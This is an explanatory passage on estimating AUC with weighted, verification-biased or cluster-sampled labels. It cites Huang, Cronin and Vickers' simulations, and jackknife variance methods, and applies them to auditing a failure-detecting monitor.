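Huang studied this estimator for biomarkers that are too expensive to measure in everyone. Researchers often match healthy controls to patients by age or other traits. This doesn't change the marker's accuracy within each matched group, but it biases the overall AUC. In one simulation with 400 cases, 400 matched controls and a useless marker, the unweighted 95% interval contained the true overall AUC of 0.5 only about 10% of the time, and the weighted interval about 95% of the time. Huang recommends basing the weights on the share of people actually sampled from each group, even when the planned sampling probability is known, because this makes the estimate more precise.

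Weighting removes the bias, but it can leave a very noisy estimate. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. The test had an AUC of 0.75, and people with higher results were more likely to get a definitive diagnosis. The corrected AUC was nearly unbiased on average:

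| People with a definitive diagnosis | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 30% | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 10% | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |

In the last row, doctors verified 34% of people in the highest tenth of test results but only 0.6% in the lowest tenth. Each sick person found in the lowest tenth therefore stood for about 167 people, and most samples contained none. When Cronin and Vickers kept the overall verification rate at 10% but varied the rate across test results only from 6% to 14%, the range narrowed to 0.677 to 0.820 and coverage rose to 93%. A simple random sample of 500 would do about as well. Verifying 60% of people but almost nobody with a low result gave coverage of 67%.

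For estimating an AUC, concentrating labels on high-scoring answers can be worse than choosing answers at random, even though it finds more failures. If the auditor also wants to find as many failures as possible, the simplest solution is to draw a random sample for the AUC and search the high scores separately. If one sample has to serve both purposes, every answer needs a reasonable chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of being labeled.

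The auditor also has to know the selection probabilities. Cronin and Vickers's correction assumes that only the test result influenced who got a diagnosis. An archive of user complaints violates this assumption if people complain more about failures that are easy to notice, because those failures may also be easier for the monitor to detect.

### Standard errors for a weighted sample

DeLong's variance formula gives every label the same weight, so it doesn't apply to a sample with unequal selection probabilities. Huang derives formulas for the overall AUC. For a pooled within-stratum AUC, it is easier to estimate the variance by recomputing the AUC on altered versions of the sample than to derive a formula.

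Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, test such methods for surveys that first sample clusters, such as neighborhoods, and then people within them. In an audit, the clusters could be prompts and the people their answers. Their jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time. If sampling group g contains $a_g$ clusters, the auditor multiplies the weights of the group's other clusters by $a_g/(a_g-1)$ and recomputes the AUC. The variance estimate is

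$$\sum_g\frac{a_g-1}{a_g}\sum_{j=1}^{a_g}\big(\hat A_{-gj}-\hat A\big)^2,$$

where $\hat A_{-gj}$ is the AUC without cluster j of group g. The groups here are the ones the auditor sampled from, such as prompt categories, and they needn't match the length strata used for the AUC. An auditor can put the pooled within-stratum AUC in place of the overall AUC, recalculating any count-based weights each time.

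Iparragirre and colleagues simulated surveys of about 1,700 or 3,400 people with two to ten clusters in each of five groups. The jackknife and a bootstrap that draws $a_g-1$ clusters per group had coverage close to the nominal level. An ordinary bootstrap of individual people gave intervals that were too narrow, and its coverage got worse when the sample had more people but the same number of clusters. The ordinary bootstrap did better in paired comparisons of two models whose inputs were related to the survey design in the same way, probably because much of the clustering effect cancels in the difference.
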